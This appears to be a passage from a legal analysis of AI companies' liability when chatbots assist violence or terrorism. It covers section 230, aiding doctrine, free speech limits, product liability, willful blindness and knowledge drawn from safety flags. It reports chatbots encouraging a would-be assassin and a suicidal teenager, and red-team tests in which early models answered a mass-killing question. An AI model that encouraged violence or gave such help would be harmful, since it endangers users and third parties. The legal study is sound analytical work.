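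Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from section 230. Congress had not passed it when Seeborg decided *Bouck*, so he had to apply the 1996 text.

### Why Henderson and colleagues expect most aiding claims to fail

Even if a chatbot's answer is the company's act, aiding requires a guilty mind, which is often hard to find. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this with Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into royal grounds with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen. Chail had told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." It also called his plan "very wise". Krook thinks a person who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law requires so little encouragement. In one case the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough for a husband to answer "oh goody" when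 someone tells him they intend to kill his wife. But software can't have a guilty mind, and the judge in Chail's case did not focus on Replika's liability.

Henderson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about US law by combining two cases. The first is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who used it murdered three people. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. Paladin conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it had intended to help criminals. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment would not protect a publisher with that purpose, and that the instructions were too detailed to count as abstract advocacy. The court expected such evidence of intent to be available "in only the rarest case".

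The second case is *Taamneh*. Under what Henderson and colleagues call the *Paladin-Taamneh* standard, negligence is not enough for aiding, and neither, probably, is general knowledge that a model gives advice that helps criminals. They see three main exceptions:

- *Malicious fine-tuning.* Someone retrains a model specifically for harmful use. A researcher had already trained one on hate speech from the forum 4chan and set it to post there.
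- *Known specific misuse.* A company knows of particular instances connected with a crime, or is willfully blind to them.
- *Rewarding harmful help.* A company tells the people who rate its model's answers to reward helpfulness whatever the request, and an employee knowingly makes the model better at helping criminals.

The third exception is less secure than the others. An employee who rewards a good answer to a question about evading the police knows that some criminal may benefit, but the gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* knew that too. The victims would have a much better case if the employee had been improving the model for a customer who was planning an attack.

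Henderson and colleagues may also rely a little too much on Paladin's concession. The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent without it, from the book's contents and marketing. The same reasoning could apply to a model sold as an assistant for killers. It would not apply to ChatGPT, which people mostly use for ordinary purposes.

The law of aiding has mostly developed as Henderson and colleagues predicted. *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* made it harder to base liability on general knowledge, although in the drug makers' case the D.C. Circuit accepted knowledge as enough without a wish for the attacks to succeed. The evidence has changed more. The second exception seemed unusual in 2023, but the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI staff had read a particular user's conversations and judged her dangerous. Many other plaintiffs have avoided having to prove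 aiding by suing over the company's own carelessness or its product, an approach that Henderson and colleagues largely left aside.

### How free speech law limits these claims

If a chatbot's answers count as speech, the First Amendment may require a higher mental state for liability than a statute or ordinary negligence law does. Judges have not settled whether the answers count as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, who was hearing the suit against Character.AI in Florida, said she was "not prepared to hold" that they do. She saw no explanation of why the words a language model produces express anything. FIRE, a free speech organization, calls her analysis cursory on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

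The company's best argument is based on readers' right to receive information, so it does not require a chatbot to have rights of its own. Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' rights. On that view, a user who asks how explosives work has much the same interest in the answer whether it comes from a chatbot or an encyclopedia.

The required mental state varies with the kind of speech:

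| Speech | Case | Minimum mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Urging people to break the law | *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) | Intent to cause imminent lawless action, which must also be likely |
| Threats | *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) | Recklessness about whether others will see the words as a threat |
| Encouraging illegal immigration | *United States v. Hansen* (2023) | Intent to bring about a specific illegal act, as the Court read the statute |
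| Instructions for murder | *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) | The purpose of assisting murder was enough; the court did not need to say whether less would be |
| Teaching skills to a designated group | *Holder* (2010) | Knowledge of what the group is |

Ohio convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for a speech at a rally, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the state had punished mere advocacy. Under the Court's test, a state can punish advocacy of violence only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. This would protect most of what a chatbot says in favour of violence. Chail's chatbot encouraged him well before he acted, so a US court might not find the violence imminent. But the test is poorly suited to instructions, because a person can give an attacker practical help without urging him to act.

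Billy Counterman sent a singer hundreds of unwelcome messages on Facebook. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to show that Counterman consciously disregarded the risk that she would see them that way. It chose this standard, recklessness, to protect victims while limiting how much the law discourages speech. The Constitution therefore sometimes allows punishment for speech without proof of knowledge. But threats frighten people directly, and courts may require more than recklessness before they punish someone for giving out information that most readers use harmlessly.

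In *Hansen*, a man had charged noncitizens for an adult adoption scheme that he falsely said would make them citizens. The government convicted him under a law that punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" illegal residence. Read literally, those words could cover a grandmother who tells her undocumented grandson that she wants him to stay. The Court upheld the law by reading them to cover only intentional solicitation or facilitation. Henderson and colleagues infer that OpenAI is unlikely to be liable for bad immigration advice unless it set out to mislead people.

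The cases do not require purpose for every kind of help given in words. Under *Holder*, a person can be imprisoned for teaching in coordination with a terrorist group if they know of the group's connection to terrorism, even if they want peace. Judges have also protected advice to one person less than speech to the public. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), the Ninth Circuit treated a tax protester's general lectures more leniently than his help with particular false returns. A chatbot's reply to a single user looks more like help with a particular return, but the protester knew whom he was helping, while often nobody at the AI company knows anything about the user.

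It is harder to say whether a company can be liable for careless speech. Courts have regularly used the First Amendment to dismiss negligence and product liability claims against media companies, according to AEI, a think tank. In 1991, for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on the book.

One exception is awkward for OpenAI. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld a verdict against *Soldier of Fortune* magazine for running a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. The magazine could be liable without knowing about the murder plan, because the advertisement itself would have alerted a reasonably careful publisher to a clear and unreasonable danger. In the FSU suit, which is in a federal court in Florida, OpenAI says it could not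 have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026.

The magazine case helps her only if the gunman's questions were as alarming on their face as the advertisement. OpenAI can also argue that advertisements get less protection than other speech.

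### Suing over the design: *Garcia*

Product liability lets a plaintiff avoid proving the company's state of mind, because the claim is about the product rather than the company's choices about one user. The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a chatbot character called Dany and killed himself in 2024, seconds after it told him to "come home". She sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and supplied the company with cloud computing.

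In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In 2002, for example, the Sixth Circuit rejected product claims against video game makers and others whose work had allegedly led a boy to shoot his classmates. Conway therefore let Garcia sue over the app's design, including its failure to check ages and its characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not over the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages as such. On negligence, Conway held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, so the defendants had a duty of care.

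Garcia's aiding claim against Google also survived, although aiding requires actual knowledge. Google allegedly aided Character.AI's distribution of a defective product, not one user's crime, so it could have the required knowledge without having heard of Setzer. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of the underlying technology. Conway found that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs, whereas the features in *Taamneh* were standard. Shooting victims could try the same claim against an AI developer's supplier, but they would need evidence that the supplier knew about the defect.

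No appeals court ruled on these questions. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available.

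*Garcia* would be harder to use after a shooting, because the victim is not the user and the user has committed a serious crime. Florida lets bystanders sue over defective products, but the plaintiff must still show that the defect caused the death, and the company will blame the gunman.

The line between design and content is also hard to draw. The claim that ChatGPT told the FSU gunman when the student union was busiest is about content. The claim that it should have considered all his questions together is about design, yet the remedy would be a different answer. Even strict liability for a design often requires a judgment much like the one in a negligence case. Suppose a stronger filter would stop half of all planned attacks but also refuse one in fifty novelists, security guards and worried parents. A jury would have to decide whether leaving out the filter made the product unreasonably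 dangerous.

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would define AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. States are also suing OpenAI over what it says about its product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed suits on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded statements about safety. The alleged harms include ChatGPT assisting with violence or failing to discourage it. Section 230 should give OpenAI little protection against the claims about its statements, because a company's advertising is its own speech. The states will still have to prove that the statements were misleading, but not that OpenAI knew about any particular attacker.

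### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has passed legislation that answers one of the questions in *Garcia*. Its new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot. Earlier products are still covered by a 1985 directive, although a substantial update to an older model may count as a new product.

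Under the new rules, an injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The manufacturer's state of mind is irrelevant. A company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it can't rely on its own ignorance. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but too technically complex to prove. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

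A third party's contribution to an injury does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a court found that a defective chatbot and a gunman had together caused a death in Lyon, the company could owe the family full damages, even though the gunman was far more to blame.

The family would first have to prove that the chatbot was defective, and the company would have two good replies. The directive judges safety partly by how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. That includes some misuse, such as a tired worker's mistake with a machine, but the company would argue that it does not include planning a murder. The company would also point out that, under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. The EU's top court had already held in 2021 that harmful advice in a health column did not make a newspaper defective. The company would compare its chatbot to that column,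 and the family would reply that the defect was in the software that let the answer through.

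## Can automated flags, or a choice not to look, count as knowledge?

An automated flag that nobody reads is probably not knowledge under current US law. A choice not to look can count as knowledge, but only if someone at the company already thought it very likely that a user was dangerous and acted to avoid finding out. Both questions matter even if a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own act, because liability under section 2339B and JASTA depends on what the company knew. A company's programs can check every conversation, but its staff can read very few.

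### Adding up what employees know

In law, a company knows things through the people who act for it. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision that charged corporations with the "knowledge and purposes of their agents" acting within their authority. If a safety reviewer reads a conversation and realises that the user belongs to Hezbollah, the company generally knows it too, even if the reviewer tells nobody.

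The rule works badly when each employee knows only some of the facts. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals of that size, but the bank reported none of his until a grand jury subpoenaed it. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank, but McDonough and two former head tellers were not convicted.

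The First Circuit upheld the conviction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that a company should not escape liability because no single employee combined the information.

Later courts have been wary of adding up employees' knowledge, especially when prosecutors want to prove intent, not just knowledge. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) points out that even the Bank of New England's conviction seems to have rested on one person. A witness said that a head teller had deliberately left a report unfiled because McDonough was "a good customer". In a later prosecution of the utility PG&E over pipeline safety, the judge told the jury that the company had acted willfully only if an individual employee had. When FedEx challenged its indictment over the online pharmacies, prosecutors defended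 adding up employees' knowledge, but not their intent.

In a civil fraud case, the D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected combining employees' states of mind even to prove a company's knowledge. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) had advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling contaminated materials while working for companies with an interest in that advice. The government said SAIC had falsely certified that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit threw out the fraud verdict because this instruction allowed the jury to find SAIC liable for an honest failure of communication. But it added that a corporate structure that kept a company from learning the truth could help prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness, either of which was enough under the fraud statute.

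The Justice Department has also become less interested in such theories. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti said foreign bribery cases should focus on individuals' misconduct, not "collective knowledge theories". In December he and the deputy attorney general said prosecutors should generally charge a company only if they could also charge a person.

Suppose a lawyer at an AI company has a Treasury letter identifying Cedar Trading as a front for Hezbollah, but doesn't know that Cedar is a customer. An engineer who has never seen the letter sets up Cedar's account. If a court adds their knowledge together, the company is knowingly serving a designated group.

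According to Nyquist and colleagues, collective knowledge rarely decides criminal cases, because most of those crimes also require some kind of intent. Section 2339B doesn't require intent, so the doctrine could matter more there than it did for FedEx. Still, a court would be reluctant to convict a company of a serious terrorism offense because two honest employees never spoke to each other. It would probably look for one person who knew both facts, or for evidence that somebody had kept the facts apart. Collective knowledge should matter even less under JASTA, since *Taamneh* requires "conscious" participation and nobody at the company was conscious of helping Hezbollah.

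### Is a program's output anyone's knowledge?

The rule about employees doesn't address software. Suppose a hardware shop has a camera whose software marks a customer as resembling a known burglar, and nobody looks at the screen. The shopkeeper didn't know who he was, though she could have found out.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis thinks this makes the law obsolete. Diamantis warned on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that companies will escape most liability as software replaces employees, because corporate liability depends on employees' states of mind. Two of Diamantis's articles propose remedies. *The Extended Corporate Mind* takes the philosophical theory that a person's mind can include tools that help them think, such as a calculator or an address file, and applies it to companies' algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) suggests treating an algorithm like a human employee if the company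 has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it.

A company's safety filter would easily meet that test. The company sets the filter's threshold and may let it block answers and close accounts without human review. It would be odd if a company could rely on its filter to ban a user and later argue that the filter's output meant nothing.

But treating the filter as an employee does not settle what the company knew. A human moderator who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that a user was planning an attack would not know that the user was planning one, and neither would the company. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes measuring what a company knows partly by the proven reliability of its AI systems' outputs. This seems better than asking whether a program can know things, because it focuses on how often the flags are right.

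Another approach treats the program's workings only as evidence about the people responsible for it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts examine an AI system's safety design to judge whether the people behind it took enough care. On this approach, the 38 flags that Google's systems allegedly raised on Jonathan Gavalas's account would not prove that anyone at Google knew about him, but they could show that someone had built a warning system without arranging for anyone to review its warnings. That is a good argument for negligence, but it does not establish the knowledge that a terrorism statute requires.

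### How much does a flag tell a company?

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. Its filter catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

The filter flags 99 of the 100 planners. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,999,900 users, which is about 100,000 people. The company therefore has about 100,100 flagged accounts, and only about one in 1,000 belongs to a planner. The rest might be crime novelists, frightened parents, history students and people making bad jokes.

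Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they keep 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 89 planners and 1,000 other people, so about 8 percent of the remaining accounts belong to planners. If a second team reviewed those accounts with the same accuracy, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, about 80 planners and 10 others would remain.

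| Stage | Accounts | Planners among them | Share | What it supports about one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Automated flag | about 100,100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | A reason to look; suspicion at most |
| First human review | about 1,089 | 89 | 8% | Awareness of a risk |
| Second human review | about 90 | 80 | 89% | Belief in a high probability; close to knowledge |

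A flag raises the probability that a user is planning violence a thousandfold, but the flag is still almost certainly wrong. Even after a trained person has read the conversation, the odds are about eleven to one that the user is harmless.

The true share after two reviews would probably be lower than 89 percent, because the second team's mistakes would not be fully independent of the first team's. A convincing short story about a school shooting, for example, could fool both teams.

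These percentages are averages, but a court would be deciding about one account. One user among the 1,089 may have named a school, a date and the gun he has bought, while another may have said only that he hates his boss. A reviewer could be nearly certain about the first and doubtful about the second.

Knowledge also depends on what the reviewer actually believed, even if statistics would have supported less confidence. If a reviewer was convinced that a user would attack, and the user did, then the reviewer knew, even if most such beliefs at the company turn out to be mistaken. The Tumbler Ridge families would stress this, since they allege that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible threat. OpenAI could use the base rate to argue that its reviewers had good reason to be less sure. But after an attack, a jury sees the flag that was right and may never hear about the thousands of mistaken ones.

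The example also shows that what executives can infer from unread flags depends on how accurate the flags are. If executives know that only one flag in 1,000 is correct, they have little reason to believe that a particular flagged user is dangerous. But suppose testing shows that 95 percent of the accounts on an automated list belong to people planning violence, and the executives decide not to open the list. The doctrine of willful blindness is designed for this situation, in which they don't know any of the names but believe that each person on the list is very probably dangerous.

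### The deep fryer test

The modern test for willful blindness comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by SEB, a French company. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's design. He found none, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to Sunbeam for resale in the United States. SEB did have a US patent, but Pentalpha was liable for encouraging Sunbeam to infringe it only if Pentalpha had known of the patent.

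The lower court thought it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court held that this standard was too low. Justice Alito wrote that a willfully blind defendant

1. subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha still lost, because Alito could not "fathom" any reason for it to hide the copying from its own lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

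Although this was a patent case, the Congressional Research Service report *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* noted that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Alito cited criminal cases from nearly all the federal appeals courts and named the D.C. Circuit as the possible exception. That exception may matter because many victims file Antiterrorism Act suits in Washington.

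Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also doubted the usual justification, that a willfully blind person is just as blameworthy as one who knows. He thought it was not obvious that a defense lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying on the witness stand is as bad as one who knowingly presents a lie, and he suggested that the answer might depend on the reasons for staying ignorant. He added that the majority didn't need the doctrine, since a jury can often infer actual knowledge from attempts to avoid it, and the law often lets probabilistic judgments count as knowledge.

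Kennedy is right that the doctrine departs from the statute, but his alternative would not necessarily help an AI company. If a probable belief can count as knowledge, a manager who is 90 percent sure that an account belongs to the Islamic State may know it, whether or not the manager avoided checking.

### When is ignorance as bad as knowledge?

The philosopher Alex Sarch has tried to answer Kennedy's moral question. In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Sarch imagines a car company's chief executive who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When advisers offer to investigate, the executive tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the subject again.

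Sarch argues that a person who chooses not to look is as culpable as one who knows, but only if they have badly breached a duty to inform themselves. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* says this duty arises only once the person suspects something, for example that the shoes they are buying are stolen. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, another discussion of the theory, says the person must also know that they could investigate without undue harm, decide not to, and then act recklessly.

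Sarch's version of willful ignorance is broader than Alito's in two ways that matter for AI. It covers a person who deliberately fails to take a reasonable step to learn the truth, while Alito required some action to avoid it. It also does not require the person to believe there is a "high probability" that the fact is true. Sarch thinks that someone who believes there is a 30 or 40 percent chance of drugs in a suitcase and deliberately doesn't look can be willfully ignorant. The necessary level of suspicion may depend on how much harm is at stake.

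Suppose a company stops after the first human review in the invented example and does nothing about the 1,089 accounts. Under *Global-Tech*, the company isn't willfully blind, because an 8 percent chance is not a high probability. The company faces a greater risk of liability under Sarch's theory, because people may die and a second look at the accounts would take little effort. Even then, it would be hard to decide whether 8 percent is enough suspicion.

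The company would have a better excuse for not reading the 100,100 flags, because its staff would have to read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people. That harm could make an investigation unreasonable, although the company could reduce it by hiding names until a reviewer sees a serious threat. Cost would be a weak excuse. At five minutes each, the flags would take about 8,300 hours to read, or a year's work for roughly four full-time reviewers, which a company with 100 million users can afford.

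Sarch also proposes that when employees culpably keep their colleagues ignorant, the law could treat the company as knowing what those colleagues would have learned. In the Cedar Trading example, this would distinguish an engineer who happened not to see the Treasury letter from one whose manager had ordered the lawyers to keep such letters away from the sales and engineering teams. That seems fairer than adding up everything that anyone in the company knows.

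### Monitoring, logs, tests and weights

Companies have many ways of not knowing what their users do, most of which have honest explanations. Some would leave a company ignorant only of facts that don't affect its liability.

Suppose a company learns that a customer's account keeps asking about a particular synagogue's guards, and a manager who thinks the customer is probably planning an attack switches off monitoring for that account. This is close to a textbook case of willful blindness. A company with no monitoring at all would be hard to call willfully blind, because it would not be refusing to confirm a strong suspicion about anyone in particular.

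Limits on monitoring are harder to judge. Just Security notes that prosecutors accused Backpage of artificially capping the number of alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An AI company might similarly send its reviewers only 500 flags a day. Choosing the 500 most serious would be a way to ration reviewers' time, but setting the cap to keep the company's files from showing how many threats there were would be good evidence of evasion.

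A company that keeps no record of conversations can't review them later. Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reasons to want this, and stored conversations can leak. If the company adopted the policy in advance for a whole class of customers, it would be weak evidence of willful blindness. Starting to delete one customer's conversations the week after the police asked about him would be stronger evidence.

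How much an innocent motive matters depends partly on the court. Before *Global-Tech*, three federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Florida, required prosecutors to show that a defendant had stayed ignorant in order to have a defense. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement. Alito's two-part test in that case doesn't mention motive, but he relied on the lack of any innocent explanation for Pentalpha's silence. A company with a real privacy reason for not looking should therefore write it down when it adopts the policy, rather than wait until it is sued.

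Companies test their models by trying to make them misbehave. Henderson and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety team found that early versions of one model would readily answer "How can I kill the most people with only $1?" Executives can't protect their company by refusing to read such results, because the testers are employees and what they know counts as the company's knowledge. But that knowledge is about the model, not about any user, so it would help a claim of negligence or defective design much more than a claim of aiding an attack.

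Publishing a model's weights is a deliberate act that leaves the developer unaware of what people do with the model. But developers publish weights for many other reasons, such as helping researchers or competing with rivals, and they usually have no suspicion about any particular user to avoid confirming. That would change if a company suspected that one customer was a front for Hezbollah and gave it a private copy of the model so that no requests would pass through the company's own computers. This would closely resemble the conduct in Global-Tech v. SEB, where a company copied a competitor's fryer and didn't tell the lawyer it hired to check for patent problems.

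### Laws that define knowledge by notice

Some laws avoid much of this difficulty by specifying what a company must have been told or noticed and what it must then do. None of the three laws below was written for chatbots.

US copyright law shields a website from liability for storing its users' infringing uploads if it meets certain conditions. The website loses this protection if it knows that particular material is infringing and doesn't promptly remove it. It can also lose it by failing to act once it is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. Courts have read this test more narrowly than a negligence standard. In a case against YouTube, the Second Circuit held in 2012 that the website must actually be aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. In 2016 it held that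 the video site Vimeo did not necessarily have that awareness just because an employee had watched a video containing a recognisable song. The employee might not have known whether the user had permission.

Reviewing for copyright infringement is fairly similar to reviewing for violence. A reviewer who watches a video with a famous song in it still has to work out whether the use is legal, and one who reads a violent conversation has to work out whether the user means it. But a mistake about a song loses somebody a royalty, while a mistake about a planned shooting can lead to deaths, so courts may expect more of a reviewer who reads violent conversations.

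Copyright law also disregards a notice that leaves out essential details, such as which file the complaint is about. Websites do not have to monitor their users to keep their protection from liability.

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content unless it has actual knowledge of the content and fails to act quickly. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content was illegal. The act's preamble says that a company does not have actual knowledge merely because it is generally aware of illegal content on its service or because its software automatically indexes or recommends material. The act imposes no general duty to monitor, but a company does not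 lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. This removes one reason for companies to avoid looking.

Article 6 covers information that a user provides, so it might cover a user's stored messages to a chatbot. It fits the chatbot's answers poorly, for the same reasons section 230 does.

US law requires an online provider that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent offense involving child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first failure. But the law says expressly that providers don't have to search for such material.

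Many providers search anyway, often with programs that compare the digital fingerprints of files. A match is much better evidence than a flag on a conversation, because a person has usually already looked at an identical image and judged it. Google once reported four of a man's email attachments on this basis, although none of its employees had opened them. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that an investigator should have got a warrant before opening them, partly because he learned more from looking at the images than from Google's report. The court did not treat the program's match as equivalent to a person seeing the images. A filter checking a conversation about attacking a synagogue has no known file to compare it with, and can only estimate what the user means.

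Notice rules would also be harder to apply to chatbots than to websites. Music companies can find pirated songs by searching online, but people outside an AI company normally can't see a private conversation, so notices would come mainly from the police, relatives or friends. If a woman finds her brother's attack plan on his laptop and emails screenshots to the company, the employee who reads them has specific information about a specific account. Under a notice rule like Article 6, the company would then have to act quickly if the screenshots made a crime apparent. Under section 2339A, prosecutors would still have to prove that the employee believed her, or thought she was very probably right and deliberately avoided finding out.

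## What changes where recklessness or reasonable suspicion is enough?

Section 2339B and JASTA both require knowledge, so a US company that suspects a customer of terrorism but isn't nearly sure runs little risk under either. Some countries require less. In Australia a person can go to prison for recklessly supporting a terrorist organization. In Britain a person can be guilty of funding terrorism without suspecting anything, if a reasonable person with the same information would have been suspicious. Such laws make it much riskier for a company to keep serving a particular customer it suspects. They matter less to a company that knows only that some of its users are violent, partly because recklessness requires the risk to be unjustified as well as known.

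### Australia's two levels

Section 102.7 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it a crime to intentionally provide support or resources to a terrorist organization. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the defendant knew it was a terrorist organization (AustLII, *National security and anti-terrorism laws*) and 15 years if the defendant was only reckless about whether it was one (Sydney Criminal Lawyers, *Recklessly Providing Support to a Terrorist Organisation*).

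Under the Code, a person is reckless about a fact if they are aware of a substantial risk that it exists and, given what they know, taking that risk is unjustifiable. Suppose an AI company's staff think there is a 40 percent chance that a Melbourne media firm is a front for the Islamic State, but keep its account open because it pays on time. They would probably not be guilty under section 2339B, since 40 percent is neither knowledge nor the "high probability" that willful blindness requires. They could be guilty in Australia, because the risk is substantial and prompt payment does not justify taking it.

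The Australian offense is narrower than the US one in another way. According to *Terrorist organisations*, a government guide from Australian National Security, the support must be something that would help the organization "prepare, plan, assist in, or foster" a terrorist act. Designing the group's drones would qualify, but editing its sports club's newsletter probably would not. Under section 2339B, both are crimes if the provider knows who the customer is.

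### What a reasonable person would suspect

The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 has a lower threshold for funding. Under section 17, it is a crime to take part in an arrangement that makes "money or other property" available to someone if the defendant knows or has "reasonable cause to suspect" that it could go towards terrorism. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

Prosecutors charged Sally Lane and John Letts under this section for sending, or arranging to send, money to their son Jack, who had gone to Islamic State territory in Syria. Before the trial, the parents argued that section 17 covers only people who actually suspect that the money may be used for terrorism. In *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the section also covers people who have good reason to suspect this but don't.

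Hughes relied largely on the history of the offense. The 1976 version applied to people "knowing or suspecting" how the money might be used. In 1989 Parliament replaced "suspecting" with "having reasonable cause to suspect", and Hughes thought it must have deliberately dropped the need for actual suspicion. The parents invoked the presumption that Parliament does not mean to punish blameless people. Hughes answered that this presumption helps courts read unclear statutes but does not let them replace plain words.

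He also denied that section 17 creates strict liability, because the test starts from the information the defendant had. The test is whether a reasonable person with that information "would (not might or could)" suspect terrorism. A hardware shopkeeper would fail a test like this if a customer told her about his burglary plans and she thought nothing of it because he looked honest, but not if he told only her assistant, who kept quiet.

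In 2019 a jury convicted both parents on one count, over a transfer of £223, and the judge suspended their sentences.

It is unclear whether section 17 could apply to a chatbot account. The act's definition of property includes intangible things, so it might cover computing credits or a private copy of a model. An answer to a question looks much more like a service than property.

It is also unclear which information counts when the accused is an AI company. Hughes referred in one place to information "known to" the accused and in another to information "available to the accused". The difference hardly matters for two parents, but an AI company stores millions of conversations that no employee has opened. If "available" included all of them, a company could have reasonable cause to suspect thousands of people its staff had never heard of. "Known" is the better reading, because Hughes defended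 the offense by saying that the accused's state of mind still matters.

The table compares how the three standards would probably apply to a company that keeps serving a customer who turns out to be a front for Hamas. The comparison applies only if the other elements of each crime are present and the staff's estimate is reasonable. Courts do not use percentages, so the predictions are rough. The last column relies on a 2006 money-laundering case in which the English Court of Appeal held that to suspect something is to think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it.

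| Chance, in the staff's view, that the customer is a front | US: knowledge | Australia: recklessness | UK: reasonable cause to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| 8 percent | Not guilty | Arguable, especially if checking is easy | Probably guilty |
| 40 percent | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| 90 percent | Guilty if they deliberately avoid finding out, and perhaps anyway | Guilty | Guilty |

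The standards differ most in the middle rows. In the earlier example of a safety filter, about 1,089 accounts remained after one human review, and each had an 8 percent chance of belonging to someone planning violence. A company can largely ignore accounts like these under a knowledge standard, but not under a recklessness or reasonable suspicion standard.

### Hall's review of the law on AI

Even so, British terrorism law rarely applies to people who make general-purpose models. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) examined which existing offenses cover people who train, adapt or distribute AI models. He found that liability for helping with attacks "largely depends on intent". Someone who builds a model to help others plan attacks commits several crimes. Someone who releases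 a general-purpose model with poor safeguards is, in his view, "too remote" from any attack, like a knife manufacturer.

The Serious Crime Act 2007 is a possible exception. Under it, a person commits a crime by doing something capable of assisting an offense while believing that someone will commit the offense and that their own conduct will assist it. The person need not want the offense to happen. Collecting information useful to a terrorist is an offense that can be assisted in this way, so a company might be guilty if it believes that some user will get bomb-making instructions from its model.

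Hall thinks this is possible in theory but that prosecutors would struggle to prove the belief unless someone had specially adapted the model. He seems to overstate this difficulty. Elsewhere he accepts that the creator of a general model may be "virtually certain" that somebody will use it to generate terrorist content, just as the developer of a word processor may be. A company with 500 million users could hardly deny believing something similar. Its better protection is the act's defense of reasonable conduct. Hall expects courts to find it very hard to decide whether it is reasonable to release a model that has many benefits and can also help terrorists.

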